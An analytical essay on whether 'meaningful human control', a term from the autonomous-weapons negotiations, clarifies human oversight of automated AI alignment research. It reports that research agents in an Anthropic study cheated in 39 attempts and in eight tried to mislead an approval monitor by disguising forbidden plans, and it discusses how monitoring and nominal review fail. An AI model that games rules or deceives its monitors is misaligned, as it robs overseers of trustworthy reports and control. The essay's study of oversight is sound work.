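# Would "meaningful human control" clarify or obscure the oversight of automated AI research?

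## Where the phrase comes from and what automated alignment research is

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from diplomacy over autonomous weapons. It refers to a requirement that people keep more than formal control over an automated system, though what that takes remains in dispute. AI companies now hand a growing part of their research to AI systems, including research on making those systems safe. As with weapons, the worry is that a person can have a place in the process without affecting the outcome. Nobody appears to have proposed the phrase for this kind of research. The nearest wording, "meaningful human approval", comes from a 2025 paper on autonomous AI development.

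### The phrase in the weapons debate

An autonomous weapon uses its own sensors and software to select and attack targets, without a person choosing each one. Similar but simpler weapons have been in service for years. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing by a British group that works on the control of weapons, describes one of them, the sensor-fused munition. A commander fires it over a chosen area, where its sensors search for something that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a vehicle engine, and it homes in on the first match. The commander knows how large the area is and how long the search will last, but has no further control over which object in the area the weapon strikes, and the heat of a school bus's engine could also match the pattern.

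The phrase dates from April 2013, when Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a commentary on British policy. A minister had told Parliament that weapons systems would always operate under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence's doctrine, written two years earlier, held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on its own sensor data, without human authorisation, provided the system had properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some of a mission's parameters, and that this alone is clearly not enough. A bare promise of "human control" therefore excludes very little.

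The group asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and listed some requirements, without claiming that the list was complete. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A positive human action has to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. The November briefing added an example that fails the test, a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) based the idea on two premises, that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable and that pressing a button in this way is not enough control. They treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that negotiators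 still had to define the concept, and diplomats have argued over the definition ever since.

The April paper used the phrase in two ways. It stated a duty, that Britain should commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and it defined a class of weapons that Britain should not develop, those that could attack without such control. Human Rights Watch (2016) used the phrase in the second way, describing fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the international lawyer Masoud Zamani calls this double use confusing.

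The group itself saw the duty and the prohibition as a single idea. In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), addressed to the UN forum where states discuss such weapons, it asked for a treaty that would create the duty and thereby prohibit the weapons that cannot meet it. The logic is sound, but it depends on one term. Until someone defines "meaningful", a government knows neither what it must do nor which weapons it must give up. A laboratory would be in the same position, because the phrase could mean a rule for how to review each study or a ban on some research at every laboratory.

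### Alignment research and its automation

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and alignment researchers look for ways to achieve this and to check the result. Some of their work deals with familiar faults in language models, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. In automated alignment research, AI systems called research agents do much of the work of proposing, running and writing up the studies. These agents carry out research tasks over many steps, using tools such as code and experiments.

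The case for automating alignment research is mostly about time. Carlsmith, in an essay from his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", argues that building very capable AI safely may take a huge amount of research in a short period, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He is more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science and gets feedback from experiments, than conceptual work, which is checked mainly by people thinking about it. He uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. This definition relies on the word "meaningful", as the weapons debate does.

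### One study, from question to finding

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a complete sequence of automated alignment research. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its fellowship programme. It tests whether copies of Claude can find training methods that reduce ten known alignment failures in other, mostly smaller, models. The example used here is deception, in which a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false.

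People first choose the failure and define it as a specific behaviour. They pick the benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring, and set the rules: no copying from a stronger model, no use of test data, about 30 minutes of training per attempt on one processor, and at most 48 hours for the run. They also hold back one benchmark and never mention it to the agents.

Four agents then survey the literature. Five research agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel on the same failure. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper. The system freezes the paper before any result exists so that no one can adjust the reasoning to fit the score. Claude monitors then perform the approval step. One checks the code for rule violations, and another compares the code with the paper. If the method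 passes, the agent trains the target model, a separate program scores it, and the result goes on a forum where the other agents can build on it. The loop then starts again.

When the run ends, the researchers choose the leading method that scores best on the benchmark they held back. They test it on a larger model and with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations. Another Claude monitor searches the agents' logs for cheating. The result is a published finding, which a laboratory can adopt or ignore.

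A person can act before the run (by setting the question, tests and rules), during it (by reading proposals or stopping an agent) and after it (by deciding which result to believe, publish or use). Chen and colleagues describe a procedure in which people acted before and after the run, and software handled approvals during it. Their reason is that the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. A reported result was typically the best of roughly 150 scored methods, or about one method every twenty minutes over a full 48 hours. The short papers are meant to help a person understand what each agent tried, but that doesn't mean anyone reads all 1,601 of them.

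The setup is much like that of the sensor-fused munition. People fix in advance what the system will look for and how long it may run, and the system chooses how to proceed within those limits. The benchmarks play the role of the heat signature, and Chen and colleagues say that their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. Choosing the benchmarks well lets a person shape everything that follows, but a bad choice may not be discovered until late, because the later tests are proxies too.

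In one experiment in the study, the team started 30 runs from an idea supplied by an experienced researcher and let 30 others find their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. A guided run could truthfully be recorded as having a human-set initial direction, but its score would probably have been about the same without one. A real human decision at a prominent point in the process can therefore have little effect on the outcome. The result does not show that human thinking had no effect, since every agent read the same prior literature and people had decided what would count as success.

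### How far automation has gone

Nearly everything known about the extent of automation comes from the companies doing it. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on their "patchy, voluntary releases". All the figures below come from such releases.

The best evidence on alignment research itself is the ten-failure study, released in August 2026. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the benchmark that the agents never saw. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure is the best of many noisy scores. The cheating monitor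 caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In eight of those, the agents tried to mislead the approval monitor, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan. The cheating monitor may have missed other cases, and the study notes that its agents were not strongly trying to evade detection.

Moving from small models to a company's own products is harder. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that nine copies of an earlier Claude model did far better than two human researchers at the narrow problem of using a weak model to train a stronger one. Their best method then gave no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The August study got further. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65%, against 72% for the released model.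 Anthropic describes this as nearly matching its production models, but Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score, and the audit covers only the ten failures. The study first appeared as a blog post, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later paper's narrower title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

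In September, Anthropic gave a broader figure, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Raj, 2026, *AI is now building AI*). Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. No measured area was fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. The figure is therefore self-reported and machine-graded. It also covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, where safety work used only about 6% of the computing power in a sample week, so the share of alignment research that Claude leads could be higher or lower.

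Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Automated systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, went to humans. Staff who direct agents in their daily work presumably see much more of what the agents do, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of employees, which would let them check.

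In a September post, OpenAI said that, "according to our measurements", it now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research under people's direction, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, puts the agents' output at more than three days of research for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

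### What the phrase would tell a reader

Suppose that a laboratory now states that its automated alignment research is under meaningful human control. What has the reader learned?

Applied to the August study, the statement could mean that people chose the benchmarks, that a person approved each method before it ran, that a person could have stopped the run, or that a person read the winning method and understood why it worked. These are very different assurances. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed early on that people were using the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", and urged them to be explicit about the object of control. For research, that object is still unspecified. It might be the single experiment, the finding, or the decision to train the next model on that finding.

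One answer is that the phrase makes the requirement more precise. Article 36's conditions apply to automated research with little change. Whoever adopts a finding should know how the agents reached it, should have to take a positive step to adopt it, and should answer for the consequences. An approver who sees only a leaderboard score would not meet these conditions. The phrase would then exclude cases that "human oversight" allows, as it did with "human control" in 2013.

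The other answer is that the phrase reassures without cause. It can lead readers to believe that a human was in control when the review was only nominal, meaning that a person formally approved a result but had too little time, understanding or authority to change what happened to it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) explain why this would be harmful in alignment research in particular. They argue that even if no AI system sabotages the work, its results can look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents detect. The laboratory then fails to align its next system while believing that it has succeeded. Nominal review of such a result adds to the laboratory's confidence without correcting the error.

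Either kind of laboratory could write the same sentence. An outsider could tell the two apart only if the phrase ruled out something the second laboratory does.

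## What the phrase leaves open and why diplomats kept it

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than twelve years without settling what "meaningful human control" excludes. Every general term has doubtful cases at the edges, but critics call this phrase underspecified because it does not settle whether ordinary weapons or procedures meet the requirement. They say people who agree on every fact about a common type of weapon can still disagree about whether a human controls it.

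### Who, what, when and how much

The phrase does not specify which human must have control. It could be the person who launches the weapon, but Zamani, in his article for the Lieber Institute, calls the operator a latecomer. By the time of the launch, engineers have fixed most of how the weapon behaves, and a senior officer may have chosen the area and the kind of target. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), has the same problem. It requires a "responsible chain of command and control", which spreads control over several people without specifying how much each of them needs.

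The phrase also leaves open what humans must control. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks. Zamani reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the idea to a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Some states want control to cover everything from the weapon's design to the moment it strikes.

States also disagree about when humans must exercise control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes several states pressing for control throughout a weapon's life. Türkiye told the experts in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that it did not accept a duty of constant, direct control in every phase of use. One government could exercise all of its control during design and another only during use, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

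"Meaningful" implies that there is a threshold for how much control is enough, but doesn't specify where it lies. "Sufficient" and "appropriate", which appear in most attempts to explain the word, have the same defect.

### One weapon and two verdicts

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until its sensors find something matching a stored pattern and then dives on it. This one searches for air-defence radar signals. The commander has studied the area, limited the search to ninety minutes and a square twenty kilometres on each side, and knows from tests how often the sensor makes mistakes. An operator can call the munition off until the last few seconds. In the seventieth minute, the munition finds a radar that the enemy moved into a clinic's yard that morning, and it destroys the radar and the clinic.

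A reader could argue that the commander had meaningful control, since a human chose the kind of target, the place and the time limit, understood the weapon and deliberately launched it, and someone could have stopped it. Artillery officers often know less about where their shells will land.

Another reader will say that nobody decided to attack *this* radar. The munition selected it based on a signal, and the one fact that should have stopped the attack never reached anyone who could weigh it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes this as a general feature of autonomous weapons, in that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

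Both readers are careful and honest, but they disagree about whether the commander had to control the whole search or the dive at the end of it. Article 36's wording, "individual attacks", does little to settle this, because one can count the whole ninety minutes as a single attack or each dive as a separate one.

A longer list of requirements might be expected to settle the matter. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General published a report on states' views, and Zamani sets out the elements of control that states named in it. Humans should keep:

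- enough information about the weapon and the setting to make sure that its use is lawful;
- the ability to use their own judgement, as far as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires it;
- the ability to limit the kinds of task and target;
- the ability to limit how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates;
- the ability to change its objectives or its mission;
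- the ability to interrupt it or switch it off.

The commander plainly meets the requirements about targets, time and area, and can also switch the munition off. Whether the munition can take a new mission in flight is an engineering question. But the two readers will still disagree, as they did at the start, about what counts as "enough information" and how much judgement the law requires. The list now rules out a munition with no time limit and no off switch, but it doesn't settle the case that people actually argue about.

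Zamani finds several faults in the list. He cannot tell whether the clause about judgement, which refers to the requirements of humanitarian law, means only existing rules, such as those on proportionality, or also new rules for autonomous weapons that states have yet to write. The clause might even allow a weapon to determine how far it may act without a person. He also objects that the list mixes structural matters, such as compliance with the law, with technical features, such as the ability to redefine a mission, and that it treats very different machines alike. Some munitions cannot be recalled once active, but responsibility for them is fairly easy to establish because a human activated them. A system that plans military operations in place of human staff can have an off switch and still leave a wide gap between any human decision and the final act. Zamani asks whether the requirement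 forbids such planning systems or only means that they must have an off switch.

His other objections are practical. Remote control can fail, as it often did for Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria, so requiring a person to stay connected may make a weapon less reliable. Training shows that an operator is competent, but not that the operator controls the system. Zamani concludes that the phrase works better as a framework for reviewing weapons during design and development than as a test for use on the battlefield.

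His planning systems are the closest military counterpart to a research agent that both chooses the next question and runs the experiment. Anyone can stop such an agent, but stopping it is useful only if someone has noticed that the research has gone wrong. Under the last two items on the list, a laboratory would get credit for having an off switch even if no one was in a position to notice.

### Why negotiators like an open term

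The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* observes that this gives every state an effective veto. A state that owns a weapon has a reason to block any definition precise enough to exclude it. An open term avoids this problem because each government can agree to it under its own interpretation.

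The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held in September 2026, shows this happening. Russia's delegate called human control important to complying with the law, and added that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Shortly afterwards, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both countries had joined the consensus on the same report a week earlier. The Lieber Institute's article on China similarly finds that Beijing commits rhetorically to human control but leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

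Delegations found it harder to agree on more precise words. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the experts' last session, where the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had deleted a paragraph. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, and no third word was available. Austria regretted the deletion, noting that the paragraph had dealt with the manufacture of weapons. The chair never faced such a choice over "control", since delegations could keep the word and disagree about its meaning.

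There is a respectable case for leaving the term open. Governments with incompatible policies stayed in the same talks for over a decade, and In den Bosch credits the shared draft with moving them from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. Britain's delegate expected the agreed language to start further discussion among lawyers and engineers. An open term can stand in for an agreement that negotiators cannot yet reach, but people outside the talks may mistake it for the agreement itself.

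### The American objection and the rival wordings

The United States has objected to the phrase for years, and not only because it is vague. In a statement that the Secretary-General's 2024 report reproduced and Zamani quotes, it argued that focusing on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real problems. It also said that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, since a computer may do some things better than a person.

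The argument is stronger than it may look, because more control by hand can make force follow human intentions less closely. A gunner who aims an unguided shell does more by hand than one who fires a missile that steers itself, but the missile is more likely to hit the intended target and miss the house beside it. The guided runs in the August study by Chen and colleagues are a milder case, since they had more human input and scored about the same.

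American policy therefore emphasises judgement. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is no more definite than "meaningful", but the change from control to judgement matters. Control suggests a lasting hold on the process, whereas a person can exercise judgement once, at the beginning, and then leave. The researchers who chose the benchmarks in the August study used a great deal of judgement, so they would pass a test of judgement more easily than a test of control.

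By December 2025 the experts' draft had combined the two nouns in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft does not use the word "meaningful". The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, or UNODA (2026), lists a side event that campaigners held at the September session on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". So the diplomats kept the idea and left its meaning open, while the phrase itself survives mainly among campaigners, scholars and the Red Cross.

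Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March the American delegation would not accept even the combined wording. It refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Some delegations argued that control was not a term of existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard addresses this century's problems, whatever terms the older law uses. Many delegations rejected the American proposal as too weak to protect civilians.

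The proposal would have changed the test a good deal. Good faith describes a person's state of mind. An operator with ten seconds and a poor picture on the screen acts in good faith if he sincerely tries to judge. So does a reviewer who sincerely approves an alignment result she has had no time to understand. A good-faith requirement excludes cynical approval but allows most nominal review.

Varella also quotes the reported terms of a contract between OpenAI and the American defence department, which show another way a requirement can lose its content. Under those terms, OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit depends on other rules, and the department's main rule on the subject requires human judgement rather than human control. If no other rule explicitly requires "human control", a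 lawyer could argue that the clause restricts very little.

### What happened to the text in 2026

The December draft listed measures for achieving human judgement and control. A human had to assess the legal obligations. The people responsible had to be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system could not significantly modify its own mission without human intervention, and someone had to be able to deactivate it in time. It was also confined to a defined perimeter and to military objects. On paper, these measures answer much of the charge of underspecification.

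In July the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report, and two organisations that wanted a strong text said which parts mattered. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the detailed measures under the requirement of human judgement and control. It also defended a separate requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and argued that testing and predictability are essential to meaningful human control. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty made the seemingly trivial request that the word "human" be attached to both "judgment" and "control".

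Two days later the chair, In den Bosch, presented a revised draft. In December the experts had written that states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects. In den Bosch now said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that these things *can* be understood. He also acknowledged that paragraph 39 contained terms that, according to some delegations, were not agreed in humanitarian law and were interpreted in different ways. In the July draft, paragraph 39 contained the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. He had added explanations of the terms in the hope of keeping them.

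The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September, after stopping the clock to finish on the official last day. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped all four terms despite the explanations, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version kept human control and judgement, but it also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it narrowed the relevant law from international law in general to humanitarian law.

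Accounts of the report's exact wording differ, and the difference bears on Docherty's request. Human Rights Watch summarises the report as requiring "human control and judgment". The chair, presenting it the following week, spoke of "control and human judgment", and Türkiye had used the same order just before the adoption. If the report uses their wording, "human" modifies only "judgment", and a government could argue that software may supply the control. The chair also said the report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Applied to research, that requirement would be met by a reviewer who was able to understand a result but did not, and the review would then be largely nominal.

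Türkiye stated its interpretation before the text was adopted without a vote. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. She added that the paragraph on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. On that reading, the text places no new legal constraint on the commander of the loitering munition or anyone else who was already acting lawfully.

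The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, took up the report in November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, one of those words was "negotiate", which some delegations would not accept in the mandate, so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as A News reports.

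### An empty phrase, or the effect of consensus

This history will satisfy anyone who already thought the phrase empty. The words about human control survived a negotiation that removed nearly everything an inspector could check. They were easy for governments to keep because a state could sign them while declaring that they changed nothing.

But the same process also weakened words whose meaning nobody disputes, such as "shall" and "negotiate", the latter of which lost out to "develop". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames the long stalemate on states that use the consensus rule to block progress, and the voting record supports this. In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, yet a month later a few objectors could still keep "negotiate" out of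 the mandate. Each of the convention's 128 parties has a veto, so almost any requirement with consequences will be weakened.

The American resistance is also evidence that the phrase has meaning. If the US government had thought "human control" meant nothing, it would have had little reason to oppose the phrase for years and propose a substitute, and Türkiye would not have needed to disclaim it. Both seem to have feared that someone might later interpret the words as imposing demanding requirements.

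Consensus explains most of what happened, but not why control was kept when explainability was dropped. Delegations complained that they disagreed about what both sets of terms meant, so vagueness cannot be the reason. A likelier explanation is that predictability and reliability are properties of the machine, so an engineer can test for them and a weapon can fail. A state can show that it has human judgement and control by pointing to its own chain of command. If this is right, an AI company would have the same incentive. It could keep a promise of a human role in its automated research by changing an organisation chart, whereas keeping a promise that people can trace and explain each finding might require it to discard findings.

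Still, a company or a legislature doesn't need agreement from 128 parties, as the diplomats did, so it could write down now what the reviewer must know and be able to do. The weapons talks are therefore poor evidence that nobody can define the phrase, though they give good reason to expect that people who disagree will adopt it without a definition, each expecting to use their own.

### Three attempts to give the phrase content

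Scholars have offered definitions that did not need diplomats' approval. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know of the target, the weapon and the context; and the weapon's designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed for effective control. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a standard so strict that ordinary weapons would fail it, since soldiers have always fired at places they could not fully see.

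Their definition improves the argument about the munition at the clinic without settling it. Both readers can agree that the launch was a conscious decision and that the testing and training were adequate, which leaves the question of whether the commander had enough information. Facts can help answer that. A morning's reconnaissance was too old if radars of this type often move within ninety minutes, but probably good enough if they hardly ever move. "Enough" still needs a standard, and the law of war supplies part of one, because the information has to suffice for a lawful attack. Anyone who applies the definition to alignment research has to say what the reviewer's information must suffice *for*. An obvious candidate is deciding whether the result is true, which requires far more than deciding whether the agents followed the rules of the run.

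Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, defends some of the vagueness. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she accepts that imprecision has helped the idea win support and lets it adapt to new weapons. But she worries that a bad interpretation could undercut existing protections, so she argues that humanitarian law should set a floor. Any interpretation would have to require at least what the law already demands. For example, an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants would still be unlawful even if a human launched it.

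Türkiye's statement treats the same body of law as the most that can be required. Any party that dislikes the phrase can do the same, and setting a minimum requirement cannot by itself prevent this. Automated research has a more basic problem, because there is no settled law on when a laboratory may rely on a finding. Scientific practice offers some minimum standards, such as honest reporting and separate data for testing. The August study largely followed them, but they don't settle whether any person must understand the winning method.

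Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, propose rules of the form "if the mission has these features, then humans must have at least this much control" instead of a single level of control. The features include what the weapon is for, where it operates and how well its sensors work there. The default is a demanding level of control, in which a human chooses the target. Looser control, in which the system attacks unless a person vetoes it in time, requires an agreed exception, such as one for defence against incoming missiles.

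This is the best answer to the American complaint about a single standard for every context. Control still varies with the context, but the rules fix the variation in advance, so a commander cannot decide afterward that the context called for little. This approach would also suit research better than a uniform rule. A thirty-minute experiment on a small model could need only limits set beforehand, while a change to the training of a company's next flagship model could need a person who can reconstruct the argument for it. But somebody has to write the rules and grade the cases, and all the disagreement that "meaningful" had concealed would return then, although in a form that people can argue about line by line.

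Philosophers have instead asked whether a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and whether its results trace back to a person who understands the system. These conditions, called tracking and tracing, concern the nature of control more than its amount.

### How other open words gained their content

Defenders of the phrase can also reply that the law is full of words like "meaningful". The word "reasonable" does not by itself specify what a driver or a surgeon must do, yet it has been the standard in negligence law for nearly two centuries. On this view, "meaningful" is a newer term that will become more specific with use.

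The word "reasonable" shows how that works. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he was liable only if he had failed to act in good faith, to the best of his own judgement. The court rejected that standard because a rule that varied with each person's judgement would be no rule at all, and it held him to the caution of a prudent man. The wording that the American delegation proposed in 2026 is close to the standard the court rejected.

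Nearly a century later, an American appeals court decided the case of the *T. J. Hooper*, a tugboat that lost its barge in a storm. The tug had missed the weather warnings because it had no working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tug's owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a sensible precaution. After that, a company could not assume that a practice was reasonable just because it was common.

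In both cases the word gained a clearer meaning because people who had suffered a loss could complain. Independent bodies have now decided thousands of these complaints, giving reasons that later courts and insurers could use. The losing side had to pay, so others in the same position took notice.

"Proportionate", in the law of war, has had much less of this help. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Few courts have ruled on the question since, and much of the word's meaning comes from military manuals and the lawyers who advise commanders. Its limits remain more disputed than those of negligence. "Meaningful human control" has had even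 less help. After thirteen years of papers and conferences, there is apparently no case that anyone lost for lacking such control, so it is not surprising that the phrase's meaning remains unsettled.

AI research resembles the weapons talks more than the law of negligence. When a laboratory accepts a mistaken alignment result after a nominal review, the harm may come later, through a model that behaves badly for reasons nobody connects with the review, and the records of the review stay inside the company. A person harmed by the model could perhaps sue over the product, but the court seems unlikely to consider whether a particular reviewer understood a particular finding.

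Science does have one institution with some of the features needed to enforce an open-ended standard. American rules on publicly funded research define misconduct partly as a "significant departure" from accepted practice, a phrase as open as any in this debate. Investigators apply it to actual cases, the government publishes findings, and a researcher can lose access to federal money. But the rules cover only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and exclude honest error. They do not apply to privately funded work at an AI company, and would not apply to a reviewer who approved a wrong result in good faith.

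The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to admit could produce something closer to case law. They would need to examine particular approvals, decide whether the human's part in each was adequate, and publish their decisions with reasons that other laboratories could follow. A company would also have to lose something when a decision went against it, such as permission to use the finding.

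## Human involvement compared with human influence

A person is involved in a process when they have a recorded place in it, such as a signature or an approval step. Their influence is the difference their judgement makes to the outcome, compared with the same process without that judgement. Anyone deciding whether a human's part in an approval was adequate would start with the laboratory's records, which mostly show involvement.

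To isolate the influence of a reviewer's judgement, we can compare the actual outcomes with those that would have occurred if the reviewer had signed everything. The reviewer influenced the outcomes that differ. A comparison with having no reviewer at all can overstate this influence. If a laboratory adopts no finding without a signature, it would adopt nothing without the reviewer, but this shows only that the signature is necessary.

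Involvement and influence can occur separately. The operator in Article 36's example presses a button for every attack, so he is involved in each one, but his judgement influences none of them. Conversely, a colleague from another team might read a draft over lunch and notice that test data had leaked into the training data. The team would then withdraw the finding, but the records would not mention her.

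A reviewer who rejected findings by rolling a die would influence many outcomes without improving the research, so it matters what the human is there to do. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, criticizes most proposals on military AI for relying on vague calls for human control or judgement. She wants a clear taxonomy of the purposes, types and targets of human engagement. In alignment research, the reviewer's purpose is presumably to stop flawed findings from shaping a model.

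### Four hundred findings a week

A hypothetical laboratory shows how much human involvement and human influence can differ. Its agents produce 400 findings a week, of which 40 are flawed, though nobody knows which. Two reviewers have a combined 80 hours a week to check them, or 12 minutes per finding. They reject 15% of the flawed findings and 1% of the sound ones.

In an average week they therefore reject 6 flawed findings and 3.6 sound ones, and approve the other 34 flawed findings. Reviewers sign a verdict on every finding, so human involvement is complete. But they change only 9.6 of the 400 outcomes, or 2.4%, and more than a third of those changes are mistakes.

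Now suppose the reviewers spend the same 80 hours on 40 findings chosen at random. They study each for two hours and catch 80% of flaws, or about 3.2 of the four flawed findings in the sample on average. If nothing else changes, this is worse than the quick review, because almost 37 flawed findings go through, most of them unread.

But the reviewers can also use the sample to judge the whole batch. Each finding in the sample has an 8% chance of being flawed and caught (10% of findings are flawed, and reviewers catch 80% of those). The chance that they catch at least one flawed finding in a week is 1 − 0.92⁴⁰, or about 96%. If the laboratory halts the whole batch whenever that happens, very few flawed findings get through.

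| | All 400, 12 minutes each | Random 40, two hours each, no halt | Random 40, two hours each, with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings with a reviewer's verdict | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Flawed findings caught | 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Flawed findings adopted, weekly average | 34 | 36.8 | about 1.4 |

The reviewers sign a tenth as many findings but control far more, only because of the halt. The halt also delays about 360 sound findings and doesn't separate them from the flawed ones, so someone still has to work out what went wrong and check the rest of the batch for the same fault. If managers release the batch on Monday without doing this, the reviewers will have influenced only the three or so findings they caught.

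A laboratory would also have to decide how many rejections should trigger a halt. Suppose the two-hour study wrongly rejects 1% of sound findings, as the quick review does. If one rejection were enough, the laboratory would halt in about a third of weeks with no flawed findings. Requiring two would reduce this to about 6%, and the laboratory would still halt in 88% of weeks with 40 flawed findings.

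The quick review could also trigger a halt. It produces about four mistaken rejections in a clean week and 9.6 rejections in a week with 40 flaws. A rule that halted the batch at seven rejections would stop about 86% of the flawed weeks and 11% of the clean ones, which is nearly as good as the sample. Most of the gain therefore comes from the halt itself. The longer study adds an understanding of the flaw, which the laboratory needs to decide what to do with the other findings.

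### Controls that nobody has to use

A laboratory could give its reviewers the power to halt a batch without ever expecting them to use it. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) finds the same weakness in the norms that states were discussing in April 2026. Under those norms, control means having mechanisms to intervene and a chain of command whose members can answer for harm. He accepts that these can create the conditions for control, and that applying them in good faith would require some deliberation. But he argues that control can't consist of following a checklist or having "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". A user could have everything the norms describe and no continuing duty to use any of it.

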